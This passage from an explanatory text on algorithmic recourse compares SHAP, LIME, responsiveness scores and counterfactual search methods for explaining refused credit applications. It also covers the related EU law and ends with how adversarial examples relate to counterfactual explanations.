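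The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. An attribution doesn't show whether the decision would have changed. But the wording doesn't require this explanation or limit it to changes the person can make. Such assessments can use date of birth, address and sex, so a company might truthfully explain that an older customer would have got the contract.

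A company can't avoid the duty just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Applicants can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but the lender doesn't have to describe a change that would alter the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it matters most for decisions made partly by a human.

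When Article 86 starts to apply is open to argument. The original date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as credit to 2 December 2027. But the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, explains that obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their old dates. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so on this reading it has applied since August 2026. A lender might reply that a right tied to high-risk systems has no practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

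### Importance and the power to change a decision

A principal reason can be accurate and still be useless to the applicant, because a feature that matters to a prediction may not be able to change the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* makes this argument by distinguishing predictions from decisions. A lender combines a predicted risk of default with other considerations, and may accept a fairly risky borrower if the interest rate is high enough. Conversely, a feature that barely affects the predicted risk can still change the decision by moving an applicant across the threshold.

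The paper gives the example of a refused applicant whose two most important features are annual income and loan amount. The applicant cannot tell from the importance scores whether changing one feature would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing both would fail.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the average applicant has a 8% risk of default and this applicant has a 20% risk. SHAP attributes 7 percentage points of the difference to income and 5 to the loan amount. If the model is linear, moving income to its average would reduce the risk to 13%, moving the loan amount to its average would reduce it to 15%, and doing both would reduce it to 8%. The outcome depends on the bank's limit:

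| Highest risk the bank accepts | Change income only | Change loan amount only | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Approved | Refused | Approved |
| 10% | Refused | Refused | Approved |
| 7% | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The paper proposes explaining a decision with a set of inputs that is just large enough to change it. With a limit of 14%, that set is income alone, and with 10%, it is income and loan amount, so a reader knows that changing only one of them would not be enough.

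Such a set explains the decision better than importance scores do, but it may not offer recourse. The paper often tests an input by removing the evidence it provides. For instance, a bank's software might flag a card payment made abroad that it would not have flagged in the cardholder's own country. The location explains the flag, but the cardholder can't change where the payment was made.

Two tests show whether an important feature can also affect the decision. A feature is necessary if changing it alone can alter the outcome. It is sufficient if the outcome stays the same while the feature keeps its value, however the other features change.

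Both tests matter to a borrower because changing a necessary feature could get them the loan by itself, while a sufficient feature would prevent approval whatever else they changed. In the table's first row, if no feature can move beyond its average, the loan amount is neither. Changing only the loan amount leaves the risk at 15%, and an applicant can get approval by changing income instead. Yet the loan amount accounts for 5 of the 12 percentage points, and a letter with room for four reasons would include it.

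### Counting the changes that work

Cheon and colleagues propose to choose reasons by a different number, the responsiveness score. It is the share of permitted changes to one feature that yield the wanted decision:

μⱼ(x) = (reachable inputs that get the wanted decision) / (all reachable inputs)

The reachable inputs are those the person could get to by changing feature j. They also reflect any other changes that follow automatically. For example, an applicant who adds three years to their account history will also be three years older.

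The calculation has three steps:

1. Experts write down what changes each feature permits. Age can't change by itself, the number of late payments has to be a whole number, and someone without a savings account can't have a savings balance.
2. A program lists every reachable input for the feature, or draws a random sample if there are too many.
3. The lender runs the model on those inputs and counts the approvals.

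Cheon and colleagues illustrate the score with an invented applicant aged 24 who has three loans and no guarantor. The model refuses this applicant, and its other decisions are as follows:

| Change | Loans | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay one loan | 2 | No | Approved |
| Repay two loans | 1 | No | Refused |
| Repay all three loans | 0 | No | Approved |
| Find a guarantor | 3 | Yes | Approved |

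Two of the three permitted changes to the number of loans work, so that feature scores 2/3. The only permitted change to the guarantor feature works, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

SHAP can miss the loans. If the baseline is an applicant of the same age with one loan and a guarantor, the missing guarantor gets a score of −1 and the three loans get 0. A letter based on these scores would give the applicant no reason to repay a loan, although repaying one would be enough to get approved.

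If every feature has a responsiveness score of zero, either the applicant needs to change several features together or the prediction is fixed, meaning that no permitted change would alter it. Telling these cases apart requires a search over combinations of changes.

A model that looks reasonable can still give some applicants a prediction they cannot change. Cheon and colleagues describe a dataset with only two features, which record whether a borrower is at least 60 years old and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings. Of the 40 younger borrowers with high savings, 30 repaid. In each of the other three groups, most did not. The most accurate model therefore approves younger people with high savings and refuses everyone else, so nobody aged 60 or over can get a loan by saving more.

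SHAP would nonetheless list savings as a reason. The model approves 40 of the 160 people in the data, so its average output is 0.25, and its output for a 60-year-old with low savings is 0. With the whole dataset as the baseline, SHAP splits the difference equally, with −0.125 for age and −0.125 for savings. An applicant who read both reasons in a letter would naturally start saving, but the model would still refuse them once they had $60,000.

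### How often the letters would have helped

Cheon and colleagues tested how common such letters would be, using three public datasets on consumer credit: HELOC, which covers home equity loans (5,842 people), German (1,000) and Give Me Some Credit (120,268). They trained logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models on each dataset. Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees.

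For every refused applicant, the researchers produced a letter listing the four features that SHAP or LIME scored highest. They also tried versions that first removed the features nobody can change. They then checked every permitted change to each listed feature, and counted the feature as responsive if at least one of those changes would get the applicant approved without a separate change to any other feature.

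On the HELOC dataset, the logistic regression refused 56.1% of people. Of those, 41.0% could get approval by changing a single feature, 36.8% would have to change two or more features together, and 22.2% could not get approval through any change available to them. A list of features to change one at a time can't help the last two groups, so even a perfect method could include a responsive feature in only 41.0% of refusal letters.

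The table gives this ceiling for two kinds of model, along with the share of letters that contained at least one responsive feature. All figures are percentages of refused applicants.

| Dataset and model | Fixed prediction | Ceiling | LIME | SHAP | LIME, changeable features only | SHAP, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 22.2 | 41.0 | 7.3 | 22.7 | 23.2 | 29.7 |
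| HELOC, XGBoost | 53.1 | 25.3 | 6.8 | 17.7 | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| German, logistic regression | 7.4 | 74.2 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 34.9 |
| German, XGBoost | 11.8 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 29.5 | 32.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6 | 72.4 | 34.5 | 53.2 | 44.0 | 66.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 11.5 | 76.0 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

SHAP's 22.7% in the first row is out of a possible 41%, the share of refused applicants who had a responsive feature. SHAP found one for 55% of these people, and LIME did so for 18%. But 18.3% of all refused applicants could have got approval with one change that SHAP's four reasons didn't include.

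SHAP did worst on the German data, where none of the letters based on it for the logistic regression contained a responsive feature, although 74.2% of refused applicants had one. Only 9 of the 36 features in that dataset can change, so the four places in each letter could easily go to features that nobody can change.

Removing the features that people cannot change raised SHAP's share only from 22.7% to 29.7% for HELOC's logistic regression. People can change 31 of the 43 features in that dataset, so most of the useless reasons were features that the applicant could change without getting the loan. This method removes the same features for every applicant and replaces each with the next most important one, whether or not changing it can change the applicant's decision.

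The repair raised SHAP's share much more on the German data, from zero to about a third, but that was still less than half the ceiling. On Give Me Some Credit, it brought SHAP's share to within seven percentage points of the ceiling for both models. A lender that uses SHAP has good reason to apply the repair.

However, a letter with one useful reason and three useless ones still leaves the applicant to guess which one is useful. After the repair, all the listed features were responsive in only 0.2% of SHAP letters for HELOC's logistic regression. The best result for either model in the table was 22.8%, on Give Me Some Credit. These rates are low partly because SHAP letters always listed four reasons, whereas letters based on responsiveness scores listed an average of 2.3 for HELOC applicants who could succeed with one change.

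Letters based on responsiveness scores contained only responsive features, because the method leaves out any feature with a score of zero and people without a responsive feature get no such letter. This result isn't an independent test of whether the letters would help people, but it shows that the useful reasons existed and that a lender could find them.

In one example from the Give Me Some Credit dataset, all four of SHAP's top features were useless to a refused applicant. They included age, which the applicant couldn't change, and credit utilisation, which wouldn't have affected the decision. The only two features that could have changed the decision, monthly income and having several lines of credit, were not among the four.

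The table also shows that the choice of model can matter more than the choice of explanation. On HELOC, XGBoost gave fixed predictions to 53.1% of the people it refused, compared with 22.2% for logistic regression. On Give Me Some Credit, a random forest gave them to only 0.2%. The reachable inputs depend on the applicants and the permitted changes, not on the model, so a lender can compute them once and use them to compare models before putting any into use.

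### A responsive feature without an amount

An applicant who knows that a feature is responsive still doesn't know how far to change it. Cheon and colleagues studied this with a version of the Give Me Some Credit dataset that kept exact amounts. They trained an XGBoost model and, for each of 23,459 refused applicants, tested 500 random permitted changes to each changeable feature. If at least 1% of the permitted changes to a feature lead to approval, the chance that all 500 fail is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

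One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve this person at any utilisation below 50.4%, or between 65.1% and 67.7%. The applicant would therefore get the loan by reducing utilisation to 66%, but not by reducing it further to 55%. If every lower value is permitted, the responsiveness score is about 0.54, which does not reveal the gap between 50.4% and 65.1% where the model would refuse the loan.

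Credit utilisation appeared in 32.3% of SHAP explanations and was responsive in 10.7% of those. Monthly income appeared in 48.1% and was responsive in 20.6% of those. Sometimes income was responsive in the wrong direction, as with one applicant who earned $4,100 a month and could get approval only by earning at least $581 less.

This result is better treated as evidence of a fault in the model than as a reason to advise the applicant to take a pay cut. A lender could prevent the fault by choosing a model whose score never falls as income rises, and Cheon and colleagues suggest logistic regression for this. They also suggest adding thresholds to the letter, or listing only features for which changes in the direction people expect keep working beyond some point. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME explanations contained even one such feature, and none consisted entirely of them.

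### Limits of responsiveness scores

The score covers changes to one feature at a time, so it cannot help the 36.8% of refused HELOC applicants who need to change several. They need a search over combinations of features, which the next section describes.

For the main experiments, Cheon and colleagues also converted amounts into a few categories so that they could check every permitted change. If a feature records only whether savings exceed $60,000, the applicant either crosses that line or doesn't, so a gap like the one in credit utilisation can't appear.

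The score also depends on which changes experts permit. Suppose an applicant earns $5,000 a month and needs $7,000 to be approved. If the experts let income rise to any amount up to $10,000, 60% of the permitted changes work. If they let it rise to $100,000, about 98% work, though the applicant's prospects are the same. Cheon and colleagues describe scores calculated under loose limits as upper bounds on a feature's true responsiveness. But loose limits can also lower the score. If the experts permit any income from zero to $10,000, the share falls to 30%, because the permitted changes now include pay cuts, none of which work.

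The experiments used only limits that apply to everyone, such as not being able to change age at will. A real applicant may also be unable to raise their income or pay off a debt. The 41.0% who could succeed with one change is therefore a best case, and the true share of people without recourse is probably higher than 22.2%. A change with a high score can also be hard to make. Finding a guarantor scores 1 in the loan example, but an applicant who doesn't know anyone willing can't use that advice.

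Reasons for refusal also have legal purposes other than recourse, as Cheon and colleagues acknowledge. They can show applicants that a lender used false information. If a credit file wrongly records a bankruptcy, the applicant needs to see "bankruptcy" in the letter to dispute it. But bankruptcy might have a responsiveness score of zero, because nobody can undo a real one, and a letter based on these scores would then leave it out.

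Reasons can also help expose discrimination, for instance by showing that age or a close substitute for it influenced the decision. This use has narrowed in the United States. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued in April 2026 states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning policies that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress. The CFPB's summary mentions no change to refusal letters, which can still help someone who suspects intentional discrimination.

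Cheon and colleagues present responsiveness scores as a replacement for SHAP and LIME in meeting legal requirements. They suggest withholding explanations from people with fixed predictions and alerting developers or regulators instead. Regulation B makes withholding explanations difficult. A lender can't omit a principal reason even if the applicant can't act on it, and the rule has no exception for fixed predictions. A lender could send both the reasons for the refusal and a separate list of changes that would get the loan. If no permitted change would alter the decision, the lender could say so, and the applicant could look for another lender rather than spend a year building up savings that wouldn't help.

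## Searching for a change under constraints

A responsiveness score shows which single features can change a decision. But a refused applicant may need to change several, and needs to know how far. Wachter and colleagues work out both by searching for a changed input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises outputs that differ from the wanted output y′. The second penalises distance from the person's current features x. The program starts with a small weight λ, finds the best x′, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. This is much like training a model, except that the model's weights stay fixed and the input changes.

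### The nearest approved applicant

Suppose a bank's score is 0.5a + 0.25b − 3, where a is monthly income in thousands of dollars and b is years in the current job. The bank approves anyone with a score of at least 0. An applicant who earns $2,000 a month and has been in the job for four years scores −1. If d is the squared straight-line distance, the search goes as follows:

| λ | Change in a | Change in b | New score |
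|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.38 | +0.19 | −0.76 |
| 10 | +1.21 | +0.61 | −0.24 |
| 100 | +1.55 | +0.78 | −0.03 |
| Limit as λ grows | +1.60 | +0.80 | 0 |

The shortest change is therefore another $1,600 a month and about ten more months in the job. At any finite λ the search stops just short of the threshold, so an applicant who followed the third row would be refused. Setting the target slightly above 0 can prevent this.

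The advice depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute changes, because this tends to change only a few features, which makes the result easier to explain. By that measure, the previously shortest change has a distance of 2.4, raising income alone by $2,000 has a distance of 2, and staying four more years has a distance of 4, so the raise is now the smallest change.

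They also divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much people in the data differ on that feature. If that is 1 for income and 3 for years in the job, the raise still counts as 2 but the four-year wait counts as only 1.33, so the search selects the wait. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), object to the assumption that the training data alone can put features on a common scale. Four years can be a long wait even if people in the data differ widely in how long they have held their jobs.

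A search that only minimizes distance can also return impossible changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned race values such as 0.3 and −0.4. For one student with a grade average of 2.7, it returned a grade average of 2.9 and a race of −1.0. With race set to 0, the same student needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4.

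### Hard limits and proofs of failure

Ustun and colleagues prevent such results with fixed limits on what can change:

minimise cost(Δ) subject to f(x + Δ) = "approve" and Δ ∈ A(x)

Δ is the change and A(x) is the set of changes open to this person. As with responsiveness scores, each feature has a list of permitted changes. A doctorate, for example, can go from "no" to "yes" but not back. The researchers write the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A standard solver then picks one entry from each list.

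The solver either finds the smallest permitted change or proves that none exists. In the example, if income can't change, the applicant needs four more years in the job. If the list allows at most three, the best score the applicant can reach is −0.25, so the prediction is fixed. By contrast, when a search like Wachter's fails, the applicant can't tell whether no change exists or the search missed one.

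In Ustun and colleagues' experiments with linear classifiers, a solver took less than 0.1 seconds per person. Larger models are harder. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that leading solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware, but still describes scale as an important challenge.

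The proof is only as reliable as the lists. If a linear model uses at least one changeable feature and the lists have no upper limits, everyone has recourse in theory, though it might mean raising their income from $50,000 to $1 million. Ustun and colleagues prefer loose limits, so that they don't wrongly declare a prediction unchangeable, and rely on a cost measure to identify drastic changes. They measure cost in percentiles. If 30% of applicants earn between $2,000 and $4,000, a raise from $2,000 to $4,000 has a cost of 0.30. This again measures how applicants differ, not how hard the raise would be to get.

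### Several options instead of one

The applicant may be unable to make the change that is smallest on the bank's scale. Wachter and colleagues suggested offering several counterfactuals, which their search can produce by starting from different random points. An integer program can list them from smallest to largest on that scale. If changes must be whole numbers, three options in the example are just enough: $2,000 more a month, $1,000 more a month and two more years, or four more years.

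DiCE (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) searches for a varied set of counterfactuals from the start. In *Recourse Bench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) compared methods that return up to five counterfactuals per person and found that more variety meant larger changes. On German credit data with a neural network, all the counterfactuals from DiCE and from a method called Diverse Dist were valid. DiCE's were about four times as far apart (1.07 against 0.26) but also nearly five times as far from the applicant (1.10 against 0.23).

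Someone still has to choose which options the applicant sees. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations of this kind give decision makers unchecked power. A lender could always show the option that suits its own business. They also describe a tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden. In the example, two options are enough to reveal the whole decision boundary, because it is a straight line and two points determine a line.

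### Profiles that could exist

Separate limits on each feature can still allow impossible combinations of, say, age and work history. Some methods therefore penalise profiles that are rare in the data. Others search within a compressed description of the data that a neural network has learned, so that the results resemble real records. A third group, which includes FACE, looks for a path towards people in the data who already get the wanted decision.

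Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, warns that a narrow focus on plausibility can mislead people into trusting untrustworthy systems. For example, if a model approved anyone with a negative number of credit cards, a search limited to realistic profiles would never reveal this. Missing this flaw does not harm a loan applicant, but it matters to an auditor.

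### Changes that cause other changes

All these methods treat features as if people could set each one separately. Karimi and colleagues developed a causal version of the search, in which a person acts on some features and others follow. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, describe how it works. Suppose that in the example pay rises by $100 a month with each year in the job, so that a = 0.1b + u, where u stands for everything else that affects this person's pay. The calculation has three steps:

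1. Work out u from the person's current features. Here it is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6.
2. Set the feature that the person acts on to its new value, ignoring whatever normally determines it.
3. Recalculate the features that depend on it, keeping u the same.

After 3⅓ more years, b is 7.33, a is 2.33 and the score is 0. The earlier answer of four years was too long because it held pay constant.

Side effects can also make advice fail. Suppose the applicant is advised to earn $2,000 more a month and does so by moving to a new employer. The extra income adds one point, but b falls from 4 to 0, which takes a point away, so the score is still −1. They would have needed to earn $6,000 a month. Barocas and colleagues also object that counterfactuals assume a change in a feature corresponds clearly to something a person can do. "Raise your income" could mean asking for a raise, working longer hours or changing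 jobs, and each affects the other features differently.

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove a related limit. No method can always return an answer made up only of new feature values that guarantees a different decision whatever values the other features take. They find that nearly all existing methods give a weaker guarantee, which holds only if the other features stay the same. In the example, an income of $4,000 has the weaker guarantee and $6,000 has the stronger one. If nobody could earn more than $5,000, no income would have the stronger guarantee.

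A causal model predicts what else will change when one feature changes, instead of assuming that nothing will, but someone has to supply the model. Budde and colleagues' method can estimate its equations from data if the causal links between features are known. They acknowledge that incomplete causal knowledge and hidden common causes remain a problem in practice.

### What a particular person can change

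The limits so far apply to everyone, but others depend on the person. Budde and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which are features a particular person can't change, from soft constraints, which are preferences among the features that person can change. They propose that applicants sort the features into those they can and can't change, and perhaps rank or score the changeable ones by difficulty, before the search starts.

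They tested how such constraints affect the results on a partly synthetic loan dataset with four features that people can generally change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They had no data on real applicants' constraints, so they chose each person's changeable features at random. Their reference was an exhaustive search that used the true causal equations and accepted only plausible results, meaning profiles at least as likely in the data as the applicant's current one. Their own method, iCARMA, uses neural networks and favours plausible results but does not require them.

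| Features the person can change | Reference search: valid | iCARMA: valid | iCARMA: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When people could change only one feature, even the reference search found a plausible way to approval for barely a fifth of them. iCARMA still found a valid change for most people, but it usually led to an unlikely profile. The reference search's average cost rose only from 0.057 to 0.077. But that average covers only people who got a valid recommendation, so a lender that monitored only cost would miss most of the harm.

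Rankings restrict the search less. When applicants ranked all four features by difficulty, the reference search succeeded as often as before. With the ranking built into the cost function, it recommended changing the person's least preferred feature in 44% of cases, down from 61%. That advice is useless if the person cannot change the feature, so the form has to let people mark a feature as impossible to change, not just difficult.

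Budde and colleagues also simulated a race label that had no effect on the other features or the outcome. They made income and savings more likely to be changeable for 90% of white applicants but only 5% of other applicants, who could more often change the loan's amount or duration. This difference alone produced gaps between the groups in the effort and plausibility of the suggested changes. A lender that assumed everyone could change the same features would miss these gaps.

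### Twenty-seven methods compared

Ahmed and colleagues benchmarked 27 search methods on four types of model and four datasets, which cover income, criminal records, house prices and credit. For each combination, they sampled up to 50 people with unfavourable predictions. The table shows some results for a neural network trained on the credit data, which has 20 columns after conversion to numbers. "Distance moved" is the average distance between the person and the counterfactual. "Distance to data" is the average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest training records, so a lower number means a more plausible counterfactual.

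| Method | Valid | Columns changed | Distance moved | Distance to data | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 38 |
| APAS | 100% | 6.0 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 4 |
| CoGS | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 2 |
| FACE | 90% | 6.4 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 1 |
| DiCE | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 349 |
| CFVAE | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 1 |
| ROAR | 100% | 20.0 | 1.58 | 1.24 | 61 |

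CFVAE, which searches a compressed description of the data, produced the most plausible profiles, but they were also the farthest from people's original profiles. CoGS usually changed only one column, but its profiles were less typical of the data. ROAR changed all 20 columns, apparently including sex and age group, which the benchmark treats as fixed. Such advice would be useless to an applicant even though every counterfactual was valid.

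The averages appear to exclude failed attempts, so Wachter's short distance may partly reflect leaving out the hardest 30% of cases. On a linear model trained on the same data, Wachter's search worked for everyone. Other methods' success rates fell further with the switch to a neural network. On the criminal records data, CFVAE's rate fell from 100% to 38% and LARR's fell from 100% to zero.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose. Small differences in the table mean little, because one person in 50 accounts for 2 percentage points and because they mostly used each method's published settings without tuning them. The benchmark doesn't yet include causal methods. It also measures effort by distance, which they call a proxy for what people can do.

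### Attributing the change itself

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) introduces CF-SHAP, which combines counterfactuals with attributions by using counterfactuals as the baseline for SHAP. If the baseline in the example is the nearest approved profile, with a = 3.6 and b = 4.8, income's SHAP value is 0.5 × (2 − 3.6) = −0.8 and the value for years in the job is 0.25 × (4 − 4.8) = −0.2. They add up to −1, the applicant's shortfall. The approval threshold affects these SHAP values because, unlike an ordinary baseline, this one depends on the threshold.

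CF-SHAP also gives a direction for each feature, based on whether the counterfactuals' average value is higher or lower than the applicant's, so the applicant doesn't have to guess it from the sign of the feature's score.

In their experiments, Albini and colleagues used the 100 most similar training examples that had received the other decision as counterfactuals. They tested CF-SHAP on two loan datasets and one wine dataset, with simulated users who changed the highest-scoring features in the reported direction until the decision switched. On all three datasets, CF-SHAP more often let these users switch the decision with smaller changes than SHAP did with any of three ordinary baselines.

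But a real borrower doesn't know when to stop, as the simulated users did. CF-SHAP gives a direction and a ranking but no amount, although the counterfactuals it uses contain amounts. Averaging them can also give a misleading direction. Suppose the portrait website rejects a picture of a person slightly lighter than the background, and its accepted neighbours are evenly split between much lighter and much darker people. Their average contrast is about zero, so CF-SHAP suggests reducing the contrast, which at first makes the portrait worse.

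Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, start from a single counterfactual and divide up the improvement in the model's output between the original input and the changed one. The difficulty is how to share out gains that arise only when features change together. For the function x₁·x₂², moving both features from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, and changing only one of them does nothing. Ordinary Shapley values give each feature half. Aumann-SHAP divides each feature's move into many small steps and averages over the orders in which those steps could occur. As the steps shrink, the shares approach those of integrated gradients along the straight line between the two inputs, which are

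∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3 for x₁ and ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3 for x₂

On German credit data, this changed the ranking of features for 17 of 138 applicants. For one applicant, a counterfactual changed four features and raised the score by 0.657. Aumann-SHAP increased the share credited to the checking account from 0.333 to 0.439 and cut the share for credit history from 0.177 to 0.093. Belahcen and Mussard also turned an image of a handwritten 1 into a 7 by copying over the 109 pixels that differed. The classifier's probability for "7" reached 50% after four pixels when they were copied in Aumann-SHAP's order, after five in the order of ordinary Shapley values, and after 14 when the pixels with the largest differences were copied first.

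Belahcen and Mussard suggest that such rankings matter for deciding which feature a client should change first, but a client who changes only that feature may gain nothing. In the earlier example of the savings and retirement accounts, Aumann-SHAP would credit each account with three points, but opening only one would add none. The path between the inputs can also be artificial. A checking account is either open or not, so for such features the method fills in the intermediate outputs by blending the model's outputs at the two ends.

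Both hybrids inherit any flaws in the counterfactuals they start from. If a counterfactual makes the applicant ten years younger, the attribution will give age some of the credit. Belahcen and Mussard leave actionability to the method that generates the counterfactual, and neither hybrid accounts for causal links between features. For an applicant who wants to know what to do, the counterfactual is more useful than the attribution that explains it.

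### Advice that expires

A counterfactual describes the model on the day of the search, but the applicant may need months or years to act on it. Barocas and colleagues list a stable model among the easily overlooked assumptions. The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies on the decision boundary. If the bank in the example retrains its model and the constant moves from −3 to −3.2, an applicant who has raised their income to $4,000 scores −0.2 and is refused again. They would have needed a raise of $2,400 instead of $2,000 to be safe against a shift of that size.

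Several methods build in such a margin. ROAR, for example, looks for a change that would still work under the worst shift within a set range. Ahmed and colleagues tested seven such methods by finding counterfactuals for a model trained on the German credit data, then checking them on a model trained on the related South German data. For neural networks, the share that worked on both models was 100% for LARR, 76% for RBR, 70% for CVAS and TReX, 68% for ROAR, 42% for APAS and 34% for PROBE. On the first model alone, the share for APAS was 92%. LARR did best here, but it found no valid change for anyone on the criminal records network.

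Advice can stop working even if nobody retrains the model. Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, simulate a competition in which only a fixed number of applicants can succeed in each round. In their illustration, four people apply for two places and the cutoff is 0.51. The two who fail receive advice on how to reach 0.51, and both follow it. But two new people apply in the next round, one with a higher score, so only one of the two who followed the advice gets a place.

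Across the full simulations, only about 40% of applicants who fully followed advice aimed at the last cutoff and then reapplied were accepted. Ceccon and colleagues trained a program to choose a higher target by predicting how applicants would respond. Higher targets made the advice more reliable, but fewer people managed to follow it. This tradeoff was worse when the advice had to remain valid for five rounds instead of one, and when features were hard to change.

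The simulated applicants could also get discouraged and drop out. The researchers chose the rules for their behaviour rather than deriving them from observation, so the 40% is not an estimate for any real lender or employer. Whatever the rules, if places are limited, advice that works for one person can fail once many people follow it. Altmeyer similarly argues that, in recourse generally, minimising the burden on each person ignores the burden that their change puts on others.

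## When following the gradient gives an invisible change

The searches in the previous section change facts such as income and years in a job, but the same kind of search can change the pixels of a photograph. If a classifier rejects a seller's product photograph, the seller might ask for the smallest change that would get it accepted. The search would probably return a photograph that looks exactly like the rejected one.

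Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. They differ only slightly from a real input, yet the model misclassifies them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how easy they are to produce. They calculated how the network's error J changes with each pixel, kept only the sign, and moved every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction:

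x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here y is the correct class, so the step increases the network's error. To reach a particular class, a program would instead reduce the error for that class. On one ImageNet photograph, an ε equal to the smallest brightness difference an ordinary image file can store changed the network's answer. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, warn that a search for a close and valid picture can accidentally become this kind of attack.

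### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model. Suppose the model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m, and each pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by

ε · m · n

The limit on each pixel is the same for any picture size, but the total grows with the number of pixels. The table uses an invented average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 1/255, which is one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels.

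| Input | Number of values | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| Table with ten features | 10 | 0.0004 |
| Handwritten digit, 28 × 28 pixels | 784 | 0.03 |
| Colour photograph, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 5.9 |

In a logistic model, a rise of 5.9 in the score can take the probability of a class from 5% to 95%. Random noise of the same size as the gradient-following change barely affects the score, because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01, the noise typically moves the photograph's score by only 0.015. A classifier can therefore classify grainy photographs correctly and still misclassify one with no visible flaws.

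Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That change is visible, but people can still read the digits, and the added pattern doesn't look related to 3s or 7s.

Researchers disagree about how far this explanation applies to deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are close enough to linear for it to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reviews several rival accounts, including one in which networks rely on patterns that predict the class but that people don't use.

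### True of the model, useless as advice

An adversarial example is a valid counterfactual, and an engineer can learn from it that the model depends on patterns nobody can see. But the seller can't produce such a pattern by moving a lamp or choosing another background. Uploading the altered file would fool the classifier, but the seller would learn nothing about what makes a photograph acceptable.

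Wachter and colleagues had already described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that the two are formally equivalent, but say they differ in what the features mean to people. A reader can understand "$1,600 more a month" as an explanation, but not a list of 150,528 brightness changes.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, prove that Wachter's search and two well-known attacks give the same answer on linear models with suitable settings. One of the attacks, DeepFool, changes the input by

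−f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

where w is the list of weights. The bank in the previous section used the score 0.5a + 0.25b − 3, and its applicant scored −1. DeepFool would therefore change the applicant's features by (0.5, 0.25)/0.3125, or another $1,600 a month and 0.8 more years in the job. This is exactly what Wachter's search recommended.

The similarity extends to neural networks. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared how the two methods ranked features by the size of the change, using data about incomes and criminal records. The average correlations between the rankings were 0.93 and 0.97. Both methods could change every feature, so these figures don't cover searches that rule out changes to age or race. The researchers ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactuals are tricking their own models.

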